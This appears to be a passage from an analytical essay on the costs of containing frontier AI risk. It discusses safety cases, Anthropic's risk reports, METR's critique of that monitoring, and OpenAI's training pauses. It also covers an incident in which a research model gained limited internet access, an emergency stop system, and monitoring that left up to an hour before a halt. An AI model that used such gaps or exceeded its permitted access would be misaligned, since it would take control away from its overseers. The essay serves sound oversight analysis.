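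OpenAI has moved towards the nuclear approach in another way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. It has since proposed that all laboratories agree on thresholds and prove their safeguards before crossing those thresholds, but the exact threshold is still undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

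Anthropic publishes estimates of its risk, mostly in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company assessed the risk from its newer models as "low". A reader cannot tell from these words whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

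Verbal estimates of risk can't show that a company meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from one. Suppose those phrases mean 2% and 60%. The chance that such a misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail against it is then 0.8%, or 1 in 125. Other claims in the report, such as that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, lower the risk further, but nobody can say by how much without numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report's other two threat models, for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons, as less formalised than the one for misalignment.

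The report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, as Nagaraj and Lee would want. It rates both kinds "likely to be mitigated" when they arise inside the company from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts. It covers two kinds of safeguards, monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and code review. If the theorem's assumption holds, only the blocking measures can support the rating for irreversible threats.

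METR's reviewers doubted how much the safeguards contributed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

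If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the risk is low for reasons other than Anthropic's containment spending. A more capable model could then push the risk over any limit even if the containment stayed the same.

### Pauses and emergency stops as spending

When no available containment can meet a risk limit, the only way to comply is to stop the activity. OpenAI has done this twice, though without stating a limit. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold when Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered the announcement on August 18. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier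 AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

OpenAI has not published what either pause cost. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory that left 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would lose 33.6 million GPU hours, worth about $78 million at the rate implied by Forlini's estimate for OpenAI's investigation. A risk-neutral decision-maker would pay that much if the pause lowered the chance of a $20 billion loss by about 0.4 percentage points. The cost could be lower if the laboratory used the chips for other work, or much higher if a competitor pulled ahead.

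OpenAI has also built an emergency stop. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system breaks down. This makes the safeguard more reliable, but every breakdown interrupts research, and the lost time belongs in the containment budget along with the engineers' salaries.

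The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep acting for an hour before the halt begins. Spending to speed up the decision would probably reduce losses more than spending to make the halt faster, though neither would undo an irreversible action taken in the first minute.

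Few other spending figures have been published. The closest to a containment budget is still OpenAI's 20% estimate for the computing cost of monitoring. OpenAI has not published how much that 20% lowers the probability of a failure, so outsiders can't judge whether it is too little or too much.

### Concentrating safeguards on the most dangerous tasks

Strict limits would be cheaper to meet if a firm could reserve its most expensive safeguards for the few tasks that might end in catastrophe. A safeguard that makes a task cost 100 times as much would ruin the business if applied to every task, but applying it to 1 task in 1,000 adds about 10% to the total cost. This also weakens the objection that a careful laboratory would lose customers to a careless one, because customers would barely notice the difference in price.

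The saving depends on how well the firm can pick out the dangerous tasks. In the next table, the firm in the running example has a tail index of 0.7 and the same limit of 1 in 10,000. It protects only 1% of its tasks, at 1% of what the same protection would cost for all tasks, and adds no containment to the rest.

| Share of the danger in tasks the firm fails to pick out | Spending needed to meet the limit ($ million) |
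|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 2% | 0.23 |
| 3% | 0.44 |
| 4% | 6.0 |
| 5% | Impossible |

If the firm sorts its tasks well, it meets the limit for a small fraction of the $11.8 million it would otherwise need. But if more than about 4% of the danger is in the tasks it leaves unprotected, those tasks break the limit by themselves, and no spending on the protected ones can help. Basic containment for every task raises that threshold, to about 8% if it halves the danger everywhere.

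OpenAI's experience suggests that it is easy to miss a few per cent. Before July 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, because it considered those the highest-risk work. This monitoring did not cover the test behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its model Sol use tools.

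In the new system, a cheap detector inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough and expensive investigators. The agent's behaviour determines where the firm spends more, so the firm doesn't have to predict which tasks will be dangerous. The detector can miss things, but it checks every monitored task, including those that seemed harmless when assigned.

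Restricting permissions is a more reliable way to concentrate safeguards. For example, a firm can give none of its agents the power to make large payments and send every such payment through a separate system with its own approval, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend for irreversible actions. It can then spend heavily on that one system. This works for dangerous actions that the firm can identify in advance and route through a single point. It doesn't help when an agent finds a path that nobody knew was open, so the firm still has to pay for ordinary containment around everything else.
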